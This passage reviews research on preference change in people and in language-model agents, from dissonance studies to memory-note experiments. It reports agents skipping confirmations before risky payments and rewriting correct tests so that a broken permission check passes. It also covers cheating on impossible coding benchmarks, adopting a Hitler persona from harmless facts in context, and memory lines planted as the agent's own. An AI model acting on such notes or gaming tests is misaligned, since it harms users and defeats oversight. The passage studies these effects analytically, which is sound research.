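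Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, as in the usual design, and the spread was 2.20 places. The other half chose only after the second ranking, so their choice could not have caused the 1.75-place spread between their two rankings. In this group, the spread was larger among people who chose their ninth print (3.36 places) than among those who chose their seventh (1.14), as in the invented example.

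The difference between 2.20 and 1.75 was not statistically significant. But with 40 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 places, so the experiment did not rule out a moderate effect of choosing. It mainly showed that the standard method could not measure such an effect.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem Chen and Risen had offered in support of their argument was wrong as stated, although a more limited form of it holds. The experiment with the prints does not depend on the theorem. More importantly, other researchers redesigned the method to remove the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that used such redesigned methods, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect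 of d = 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it.

Other researchers removed the flaw by making sure the choice could not reveal existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told people they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, while a computer decided at random. People still came to prefer what they believed they had picked. In Johansson et al. (2013), participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. They often failed to notice, and their later preferences moved towards the face they had rejected. In both experiments, people adjusted their preferences to fit a false record of their behaviour, as Bem's theory predicts and much as an agent may follow a planted note.

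*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no such effect in a preregistered experiment. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so nearly everyone took the better of the two. They then chose between the target lottery and a new one, with a chance to win real money. Over eight such decisions, people who had earlier taken the target lottery chose it 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had turned it down. The analysis covered 586 people, enough to detect a small effect. But dissonance theory predicts a change after difficult choices, and these first choices were easy. They also gave participants no reason to infer anything about their own tastes, because anyone would take the lottery that paid more.

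### Preferences three years after a choice

Sharot and colleagues' 2012 study has the longest delay in this research. Students rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again a few minutes later and 2.5 to 3 years later. In a control group, a computer made the choices at random. These students chose for themselves only after all the ratings, so that the researchers could estimate how much spreading existing preferences alone would produce.

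After students chose between two destinations they had rated equally, they rated the chosen one higher, and the increase was still there years later. Their ratings of rejected destinations did not fall significantly. When a computer made the choice instead, it had no effect on the ratings. Existing preferences explained part of the immediate increase, but the increase was larger among students who had made their own choice before rating the destinations again.

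This is weak evidence that the effect lasts for years, because only 18 of the original 39 students came back, nine from each group. The 95% interval for the delayed rise is wide, from about a fifth of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. Sharot and colleagues found no significant difference between the immediate and delayed effects. That would put the residual share near 1, but with only nine people it could be far lower.

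The control for existing preferences is also imperfect. The control group made its choices about three years after its first ratings, and tastes may have drifted. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of what the students originally liked than choices made within minutes would be, and the control would underestimate the artefact. The students also may not have visited the places they chose. In a 1971 study of business school graduates by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci, which Sharot and colleagues cite, people's inflated view of the job they had picked faded once they were doing it.

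### The four tests applied to people

A few claims about people are firm. Arguing for a position shifts a person's stated opinion a little, at least straight away, and a difficult choice makes the chosen option somewhat more attractive. Both rest on thousands of participants. The claim that such changes last for weeks rests on a handful of older experiments, and the claims about 18 months and three years rest on one small study each. The studies also differ in which of the tests of lasting change they could pass:

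| Study | Delay | Change remained? | Shown in action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman, forbidden toy | Several weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Mann and Janis, smokers | 18 months | Yes | By self-report |
| Higgins and Rholes, slanted summaries | About two weeks | Yes | Not tested |
| Sharot and colleagues, holiday choices | 2.5 to 3 years | Yes, in nine people | Not tested |
| Dickerson et al., showers | Same visit | Not tested | Yes |
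| Vaidis and colleagues, essays | None | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these studies tested whether the change spread to other attitudes or behavior, which is the kind of transfer that matters for values. Freedman did not check whether the boys became more obedient about other toys, and Vaidis and colleagues asked only about the policy in the essay. There was also little testing of whether the new views could withstand challenge. The smokers faced temptation every day, which is a kind of challenge, but none of the researchers in the table presented participants with a good counterargument after their views had changed. Vroom and Deci's results for graduates suggest that some of these preferences weaken when people experience what they chose.

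The participants in these studies may also have remembered what they did. The nearest equivalent to deleting an agent's note is a 2001 study of people with amnesia by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues. The patients ranked art prints, chose between some of them, and soon could not remember having done so. The prints they had chosen still rose in their rankings, by about as much as they did for people with normal memory. This does not establish that a change in preference can outlast the memory of the choice, because the study used the original free-choice method, which Chen and Risen criticized nine years later. With that method, the chosen prints would have risen somewhat even among patients whose preferences had never changed, whether or not they remembered the choice.

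## Experiments within one conversation

The essay experiment is easy to repeat with a language model in the student's place. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. The essay was still in the context window when the model gave its ratings.

### The Putin essays

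Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations. In 100 of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was free to choose which side to take, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. They said they needed essays supporting Putin in half of these conversations and essays opposing him in the other half. In the 50 control conversations, the model wrote about the normal distribution.

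The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They wrote, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task", and asked for the model's true perceptions based on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. GPT-4o rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another.

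GPT-4o was told to ignore the essays, but they still affected its ratings. Compared with the control group, it rated Putin higher after writing an essay praising him (d = 2.16) and lower after writing one criticising him (d = 1.80).

Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 for each of six conditions. Half of the prompts offered the same choice as before. The others told GPT-4o which essay it must write and added a line beginning "I insist". In the results, a rating of 0 is the average over all the conversations, and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

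| Essay | Rating after an order | Rating after a choice | d against control, order | d against control, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 | | |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

These effects are between five and eleven times as large as the d of 0.26 for arguing in the 39-laboratory replication with students. Much of the gap arises because d divides the shift by the spread of responses, and 150 runs of one model vary much less than 150 students do. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article about the study, gives the shifts in points on the original scale. After choosing to write a favourable essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher than after choosing a critical one, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. Ratings after a favourable essay exceeded the control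 by roughly half of each difference, or 12% to 17% of the length of the scale. The students moved by about 6% of theirs, so the model shifted two to three times as much as they did.

The pattern also appeared with essays about China's Xi Jinping and Egypt's Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so it is not specific to Putin.

### What the offer of a choice changed

GPT-4o rated Putin clearly higher when it had "chosen" to praise him than when it had obeyed an order to (d = 0.98), although Lehr and colleagues had predicted that a machine would respond in the same way to an offer and an order. The difference was much smaller for the critical essays (d = 0.25). The offer of a choice seems to have raised ratings slightly whatever the essay, which would hide part of the effect of choice on the critical essays. In a statistical test that allowed for this, choice strengthened the effect of both kinds of essay.

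Lehr and colleagues base their main argument on this result. They accept that favourable text in the context window may lead a model to produce more favourable text, which they call a "context window effect", but they think this effect should be equally strong whether the model chose which essay to write or was assigned one. Since choice increased the shift, they conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self. They do not think it is conscious or feels dissonance, and they describe the behaviour as most likely a kind of mimicry.

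They also considered whether GPT-4o simply wrote better essays when it had a choice and then found them more convincing. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rated all 600 Putin essays on clarity, positivity and two other qualities, and adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

The argument defines the effect of context too narrowly. The offer and the order are both text in the context window. They change x in the notation used earlier for a model with fixed weights, and any change in x can change the output. A difference in output between the two prompts therefore cannot show that something other than context caused it.

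However, Lehr and colleagues are right to reject the crudest version of the context explanation, that GPT-4o merely echoes the tone of its context. Both prompts mention good and bad leaders, but the order to praise Putin is more one-sided. It contains three requests for a favourable essay, while the offer of a choice allows a case either way and mentions the critical essays already collected. If GPT-4o were merely echoing this tone, the order should have produced higher ratings than the choice, but it produced lower ones.

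One plausible explanation is that the model has learned how people infer opinions. Someone who volunteers to defend Putin probably likes him more than someone whose boss demanded an essay defending him. A model that learned this from human writing would continue the conversation as a volunteer would. Bem's self-perception theory describes the same inference, which a model could make about any character in a text.

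GPT-4o may also have recognised the experiment. The prompts borrow their wording from dissonance research, and descriptions of such studies are common in the kind of text models learn from. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested a similar possibility with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives a wrong answer to an easy visual question. None of the models detectably followed the group when the prompt left the experiment unnamed. When the prompt named it, the open model gpt-oss-120B began to conform, but two Llama models did not. Lehr and colleagues never named their experiment, so recognition is only a possibility in their case.

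The 39-laboratory replication also casts doubt on the human side of the comparison. The students' attitudes shifted even under orders, and freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. Lehr and colleagues, however, treat the choice effect as well established in people and regard GPT-4o's large shift under orders as untypical of them. If GPT-4o is imitating people here, it follows the textbook account of them more closely than the students did.

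### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Self-persuasion requires people to produce the arguments themselves. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether this matters for GPT-4o. They repeated Study 1 three times, and in some conversations the user's message supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The first experiment used the chat interface and the second used the programming interface. In the third, a single message contained the whole exchange, with labels attributing the essay to the model or the user.

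The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition, whoever had written the essay. Cummins and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was responding to its context in general and that the results can be explained without appealing to a self. They add that the context window is part of how the model works, so treating it as a rival hypothesis makes no sense.

This is strong evidence that a model can shift without writing the essay. It doesn't address the choice effect, because the critics did not repeat Study 2. The shift appeared in every condition, but its size may have differed between them, so writing the essay could still add to it.

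In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism because they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that this is not a sign of sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence.

A later experiment, in Wang and Koch's *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), kept the content of a position fixed and varied its stated author. Eight models first gave their own views on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, using a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed each model the dilemma again with an invented position that differed from its answer, and said that this was an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI.

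The models were generally more influenced by a position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. They had never given these invented answers, so the effect came from the attribution alone.

Both sides of the dispute over Putin can find support here. A model's response can depend on whether a view appears to be its own, which fits the idea that it has something like a self-concept. But falsely labeling a view as the model's own also works. Anyone who can write to an agent's memory file could exploit this by presenting a planted line as the agent's own earlier conclusion.

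A model may also respond differently to its own text even when nothing identifies the text as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how models continue text they generated themselves and text from other models. Models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were more certain about what came next after their own text. This held even when the researchers told every model to speak as a pirate. The whole explanation may be that a model assigns its own text a higher probability and is more familiar with such text from training. Being more certain about the next word is also not the same as agreeing more with an argument, so the finding does not show that models find their own essays more convincing.

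### How one answer affects the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked inside models for the effect of an earlier answer. The experiment used 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 things, such as foods and animals. The first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply to the first question and measured the effect on the second:

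κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first answer No)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "Yes". If the chance of a second "Yes" is 50% after a first "No", then with κ = 1 it would be about 73% after a first "Yes". The two conversations differed only in the token for the first answer, so that token must have caused the whole difference.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. In every model, the difference between "Yes" and "No" lay mainly along one direction in these numbers, and this direction was largely the same across topics. When Armstrong removed that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of the effect in the models trained to follow instructions.

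In context conditioning, the model's earlier answer leaves a trace in the numbers it computes during the conversation. Later tokens draw on this trace, but the weights don't change. The trace makes the model more consistent on some questions and less consistent on others. In one small model, changing only the standing instructions reversed how the model used the trace.

Armstrong did not compare these inserted answers with the same answers written by a user, so the effect may not be specific to a model's own words. The experiment does show that a single word can influence later judgments, even when nobody asks for consistency.

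### Debates and long reading

Real sessions contain far more text than one word or one essay. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the same questions again.

In the debates, two models from different companies spent ten rounds arguing opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of whether to help with doubtful requests. In the persuasion task, one model tried to win the other over. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In the research task, they found their own material on the web.

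The main measure is the percentage of questions on which the model switched between two positions. GPT-5 switched on 54.7% of questions after the debates, and Grok-4 switched on 27.2% of political questions after reading.

The percentages count changes in either direction, including any that would have occurred from asking the question twice, so they are larger than the net shift in opinion. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its net shift was only 7.2 percentage points to the right after conservative texts and 1.4 points to the left after progressive ones. A modest change of view can also be enough to switch an answer between two options. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, the debates moved its rating an average of 29.2 points away from its starting side.

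Geng and colleagues also tested the models' behavior, using tasks in which each available action implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. Another model judged which position the chosen action reflected.

| Model and task | Stated answers changed | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
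| Grok-4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Actions changed along with statements, but the two did not match closely. GPT-5's statements changed more than its actions in the debates. The opposite was true of Claude, so asking only for its opinion would have underestimated the effect on its actions. During persuasion, stated views changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

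In the reading task, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question, up to 200 at a time, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. Those sentences alone did not reliably produce the same shifts either. The overall character of a text may therefore matter more than its arguments. If so, the models shift for a different reason than a student who convinces herself with a good argument about tuition fees. The test covered only two models and ten survey questions.

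These tasks also differ from self-persuasion. In the reading task, other people wrote the text. In a debate, each model argues its own side while reading the other's case, and the design does not separate the effect of arguing from the effect of reading.

### From a changed stance to a later task

An agent's change of mind about one subject might fade as the conversation continues, or it might affect unrelated work. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities and call the effect on later tasks "persuasion propagation".

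To measure fading, the researchers asked an agent for its view on a controversial claim, argued for the opposite view and asked again. They then inserted eight unrelated questions and answers before asking a final time. When the arguments appealed to authority, the small model GPT-4.1-nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 69% of trials. In another 21% it changed its stance and then went back, so about three quarters of the initial changes lasted through the unrelated questions.

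Persuasion explains only part of this result, because the same model switched and stayed switched in 52% of baseline trials, which used no persuasive tactic. Mistral-nemo-12b's rate rose similarly, from 33% without the tactics to between 42% and 46% with them. Llama-3.1-8b's rate was higher without the tactics (87%) than with them (66% to 81%). Such models change their stated views so readily that a stance lasting through eight questions may not reflect much conviction.

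For the second part, the agent said whether it agreed with the claim, restated the position in its own words and named something it would consider if the subject came up again. This resembles a very short version of the student's essay. The agent then wrote code or researched a topic on the web. The persuasive claims were unrelated to these tasks. For example, one claim was that people should protect their own privacy online without excessive government rules, and one research topic was how to help a friend quit smoking.

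Agents exposed to persuasion spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than agents that had a neutral exchange of the same length. On the coding tasks, the agents exposed to persuasion finished in about half the time and made larger revisions.

Jeong and colleagues attribute these differences to persuasion, but the neutral exchange may have changed behaviour more, since on both tasks it moved times further from those of agents that had no extra conversation. On web research, agents took 83 seconds with no extra conversation, 96 after persuasion and 61 after the neutral exchange. On coding, they took 21, 25 and 51 seconds respectively. Agents that resisted the argument also behaved much like those that accepted it, and agents that were easier to persuade did not show reliably larger changes in their later work. The earlier conversation affected the later task, but there is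 little evidence that a changed attitude was responsible.

A simpler test produced clearer evidence about the effect of stances. The researchers skipped the persuasion and told the agent, just before the task, that it believed a claim, disbelieved it or was neutral. Agents told they believed the claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told they disbelieved it and 4.3 for the neutral group. Telling an agent what it believed was therefore enough to affect its unrelated work. An agent that reads a note about its own beliefs at the start of a session is in much the same situation.

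### A persona from harmless facts

Examples in the context can also lead a model to take on a whole character, beyond the single opinions and working habits changed in the experiments so far. In the MATS research programme in winter 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put innocuous questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. The answers were in the first person and covered such things as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him or mentioning politics.

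With about six of these facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it almost always did. Its answers to unrelated questions also changed, for example when the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored these answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how well they fit the values developers want. The average fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions offered little opportunity for the persona to show.

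The rise in identification followed the S-shaped curve that the Bayesian account of context predicts. The model seems to have inferred from the facts who was speaking and then answered other questions as that speaker would. A few lines of text, with the weights unchanged, produced far broader transfer than any of the experiments on people tested.

Models differed in how fully they adopted the identity. GPT-4.1 took it on at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score stayed at 70 to 80. The kind of text also mattered. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona even with 90 examples, although training models on them had produced broad changes in earlier research. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can bring out only a character the model already knows well from training. A note about valuing speed might therefore have a wider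 effect if it evokes a familiar type, such as the reckless programmer, than if it only records an unusual preference.

A tag could also control when the model adopted the persona. When the facts about Hitler carried the tag and ordinary assistant answers did not, the model mostly adopted the persona only for questions with the same tag. When the assistant answers carried the tag instead, the model mostly adopted the persona only for questions without it. An agent's notes could likewise have a strong effect in some situations and almost none in others, so testing the agent on one kind of task may miss a note's influence altogether.

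Berczi and colleagues compared this with a persona trained into the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts and then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers. These answers reversed 68% of the drop in the alignment score after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. Text in the context could outweigh a lightly trained persona but had little effect on a firmly trained one.

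### What is left when the conversation closes

Lehr and colleagues started a new conversation for every trial and switched off ChatGPT's memory. They also ran the different conditions in sets, on the same account and the same day, so a conversation in which ChatGPT praised Putin could come shortly before one in which it attacked him. Comparing the conditions is valid only if nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, so the design assumes a residual share of zero. That assumption is reasonable for a model with fixed weights, but the design could not have revealed a lasting change.

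The same limit applies to the stances the agent still held after eight unrelated questions. Jeong and colleagues call these stances persistent, but the persuasive exchange was still in the context when the agent answered the last question. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after the debates and readings, and leave how long the shifts last to future work. With fixed weights, the shifts last only as long as the text stays in the context.

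Experiments like these can show how strongly a text influences a model, whether its supposed author matters, and whether the effect extends to the model's actions. They can also test the effects of different parts of a conversation separately, although few have done so. For example, one could delete the arguments from the transcript, keep only the model's statement that it now agrees, and ask again. Armstrong's one-word answers suggest that the statement alone would still have some influence.

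That edited transcript would closely resemble an agent's memory file, which often preserves a conclusion without the conversation behind it. A one-line note might have less effect than a 600-word essay because it contains less evidence, or it might have more effect because it states the conclusion outright and has the agent's name on it. To find out, researchers have to let an agent write the note and then show it the note in a new session.

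## Experiments with notes carried into new sessions

A one-line note can change an agent's later behaviour more than the full conversation it was written from. Liang and colleagues, who ran the login experiment, compared the two directly. Their comparison is the closest test so far of notes that an agent writes itself, because the same model takes part in the first session, writes the note and reads it in a new session.

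### From a deleted file to a payment run

In the main experiment, a user asks the agent to do a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user replies with a complaint such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finishes the chore and saves a note. Each model went through 120 of these sessions, one for each combination of 20 chores and six wordings of the complaint.

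The agent then starts a fresh session with a task that matters much more. In 200 of the 300 scenarios, the agent would find a reason to ask the user before acting if it looked at the details. In the other 100, nobody is available to ask, but an optional check would reveal the problem. Another model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10, and those of the later tasks at 9. The researchers compared agents that had the note with agents that had a transcript of the first session or no memory. The software loaded the note or transcript automatically, so the agent did not decide whether to read it.

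For example, one user asked Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results and told it not to check first. The model noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In the fresh session, its task was to apply a monthly payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied the configuration without comment in all ten runs with the note and in none without it.

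Across the scenarios, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Opus 4.7. The results for five Claude models on 100 scenarios from everyday life, such as cancelling a care visit, were:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
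| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

All the notes came from coding chores, so the effect transferred well beyond the situation that produced them. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also skipped the optional checks when no user was present. The user had earlier complained only about being asked for confirmation, so avoiding interruptions does not fully explain why the agents skipped these checks.

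Fable 5, the strongest of these models, barely changed, but a different kind of note did affect it, so the problem may not fade as models improve. In another experiment, users described setbacks caused by feedback that hadn't pointed out errors, and complained about being reassured instead of corrected. With notes from those conversations, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them. Notes from conversations with users who had asked for kindness made models more lenient. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%.

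Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out this failure, so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Overgeneralising when writing and when reading

A lesson from one session can become too broad when the agent writes it down or when the agent later reads it. In write-time overgeneralisation, the note covers situations to which the original lesson doesn't properly apply. For example, permission to delete one file without asking becomes the note "just proceed". In read-time overgeneralisation, the agent acts on the note in a situation that the note, as written, doesn't cover.

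Suppose that skipping confirmation is right in the 20% of an agent's tasks that involve deleting scratch files, and harmful in the rest. An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm if the note reads "skip confirmation when deleting scratch files". If the note leaves out the condition and reads only "skip confirmation", the same agent acts harmfully in 80% of its tasks, even though the action it remembered was correct in its original context.

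Real notes often leave out such conditions. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

A transcript records the session itself, so it cannot be broader than the session. If a transcript causes an agent to act unsafely, the agent must have overgeneralised when reading it. Transcripts alone raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions in everyday scenarios from under 1% to 34%, so even a faithful record carries some risk.

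Notes usually have a larger effect than transcripts, and the most obvious reason is that the notes leave out the conditions. An agent with the transcript can see that the user was talking about an old to-do file. A variant in which the memory file already held an unrelated profile of the user provides some support for this explanation. As the profile grew longer, fewer of Sonnet 4.6's notes stated a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that did state a rule were about as harmful as before.

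However, the breadth of a note explains only part of its effect. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. A model may also treat a note as an instruction because someone wrote it for future sessions, whereas a transcript only records what happened. Comparing notes with transcripts cannot separate this explanation from the loss of context.

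The gap also disappeared in some tasks. When the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory. Both Opus models did slightly worse with the transcript, and the researchers do not yet know why.

Since Claude Code keeps notes for longer than transcripts, the version that usually has the larger effect is also the one that lasts.

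### Notes about the agent's own work

Most of these notes describe the user. Another of Liang and colleagues' experiments is closer to self-persuasion because the notes record what the agent itself has done. The agent finds a failing test in a small software project. The code is correct and locked, and the test is out of date, so the agent should update the test. After several such repairs, the agent's note often contains a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test".

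The researchers then reversed the situation. In 50 new cases, the test was correct and the locked code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the bug. After ten repair sessions, models altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect at these rates:

| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Note |
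|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |

In about four fifths of the altered tests, the edit replaced the correct expected answer with the faulty one. The same kind of edit had been correct in the earlier sessions.

The result does not fit Bem's self-perception theory very well. If the agents had inferred a general willingness to alter tests from having altered them before, transcripts showing the agent doing so ten times should have had a strong effect, but only Sonnet 4.6 responded to them. The other three models changed their behaviour only when they read a note that restated the record as a rule, which looks more like following an instruction. A long transcript may also be harder to use than a short note, so this evidence is only suggestive.

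Notes from the same repair sessions also affected cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the rules. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, but the researchers counted runs that reached the message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, it rose from 22% to 34%.

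### Personal memories in professional tasks

An agent may also apply memories that have nothing to do with the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with 105 professional tasks, in fields such as healthcare and finance, that required the agent to choose settings for a software tool. In one task, the agent has a memory that the user likes to skim novels, and it has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

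The researchers ran each task without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or extreme thrift. They counted the important settings that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. If r_b is the share that worsened with the biased memories and r_n the share with the neutral ones, the drift is:

Δ = r_b − r_n

Across eight models, r_b (with biased memories) ranged from 38% to 83%, and r_n (with neutral memories) ranged from 5% to 12%. The neutral memories were similar to the biased ones in length and style, so the content of the biased memories caused most of the change.

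These rates describe a worst case, because the researchers repeatedly revised the tasks to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect also came from words that appeared in both the memory and the settings, such as "quick". When Dabas and colleagues moved the memories to other tasks that shared no such words, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

The agents did not write these memories. In the main test, the researchers placed them directly in the context. In another test, memory software extracted them from simulated conversations. It often stored a personal habit as a general instruction, much as the agents had done with the complaint about confirmation. The drift was large in both tests.

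Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activations of the open model Llama 3.3 70B at the point where it chose a setting. The biased memories shifted these activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour speed or low cost. This resembles the effect of the steering vectors in Bigelow and colleagues' work, except that text in the context caused the shift.

### Restoring an agent's self-description

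Tallam's experiment comes closest to testing a note like "I value speed over checking", because it changed how the agent described itself. Under the original description, the agent was supposed to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Under the edited one, it was supposed to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited description was in place, a simulated user repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory alone.

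GPT-4.1 mini answered five workplace dilemmas, such as what to do about a suspicious payment just below the limit for manual review. GPT-4.1 judged the answers from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the edited style:

| Self-description | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Stored under the edited description | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Stored under the edited description | 5.4 |

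The share of the shift that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 ÷ 5.0 = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift therefore remained after the original description was restored. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the scores on favouring action and 0.94 for thoroughness.

These are not residual shares in the strict sense, because the memory was still in the context.

The experiment also cannot show that the edited description affected that memory, because the simulated user had explicitly told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that kept its original description throughout might have stored the same request and scored the same 5.4, but Tallam did not test this. The result does show that memories can outweigh a self-description, but it comes from only five tasks and one model family, and a model from the same company served as the judge.

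In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot without the judge, using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with three runs of each. This time the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks, that neither model had written. Tallam measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the one the model gave with the original description and no memory.

After Tallam restored the description, the answers were still about 80% as far from the original answers as they had been with both the edit and the memory. For GPT-4o mini, the distance was 0.149 after the restoration and 0.153 with the edited description alone, so the restoration appeared to have almost no effect. This apparent persistence may only mean that the measure picks up any change in the context, because the memory contained nothing about speed or confidence that could have carried the edited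 style forward. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot's results could reflect either a lasting influence or a general sensitivity to extra text.

Tallam therefore planned a larger study of 2,700 answers with a "revert and clear" condition, which restores the description and also empties the memory. The model would then receive the same input as in the control condition, so, as Tallam points out, any remaining difference would be sampling noise. Comparing this condition with the one that keeps the memory would show how much the memory file contributes. Another planned condition replaces the memory with unrelated filler of the same length, which would help show whether the memories' content matters or only their length.

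### Does drift build up with experience?

A single note can have a large effect, but agents used for a long time collect many. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn each finished task into a short lesson, store it, and retrieve relevant lessons for later tasks. Unlike some self-evolving agents, these did not retrain their weights. In the main experiments, every lesson came from a harmless task.

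The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests the agents carried out. On 100 harmful browser tasks, lessons from a fixed set of earlier tasks raised the rate from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate rose for all seven models and on all three benchmarks.

Human annotators examined cases where the lessons had changed a safe response into an unsafe one. In most cases, the lessons had encouraged the agent to act, either by giving generic steps for completing a task or by suggesting actions that are safe only in some situations, such as lighting something. But in 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases on household tasks, the lessons mainly corrected the format of its output. Formatting errors had previously stopped the model from completing those tasks, so part of the apparent loss of safety came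 from the model becoming more competent.

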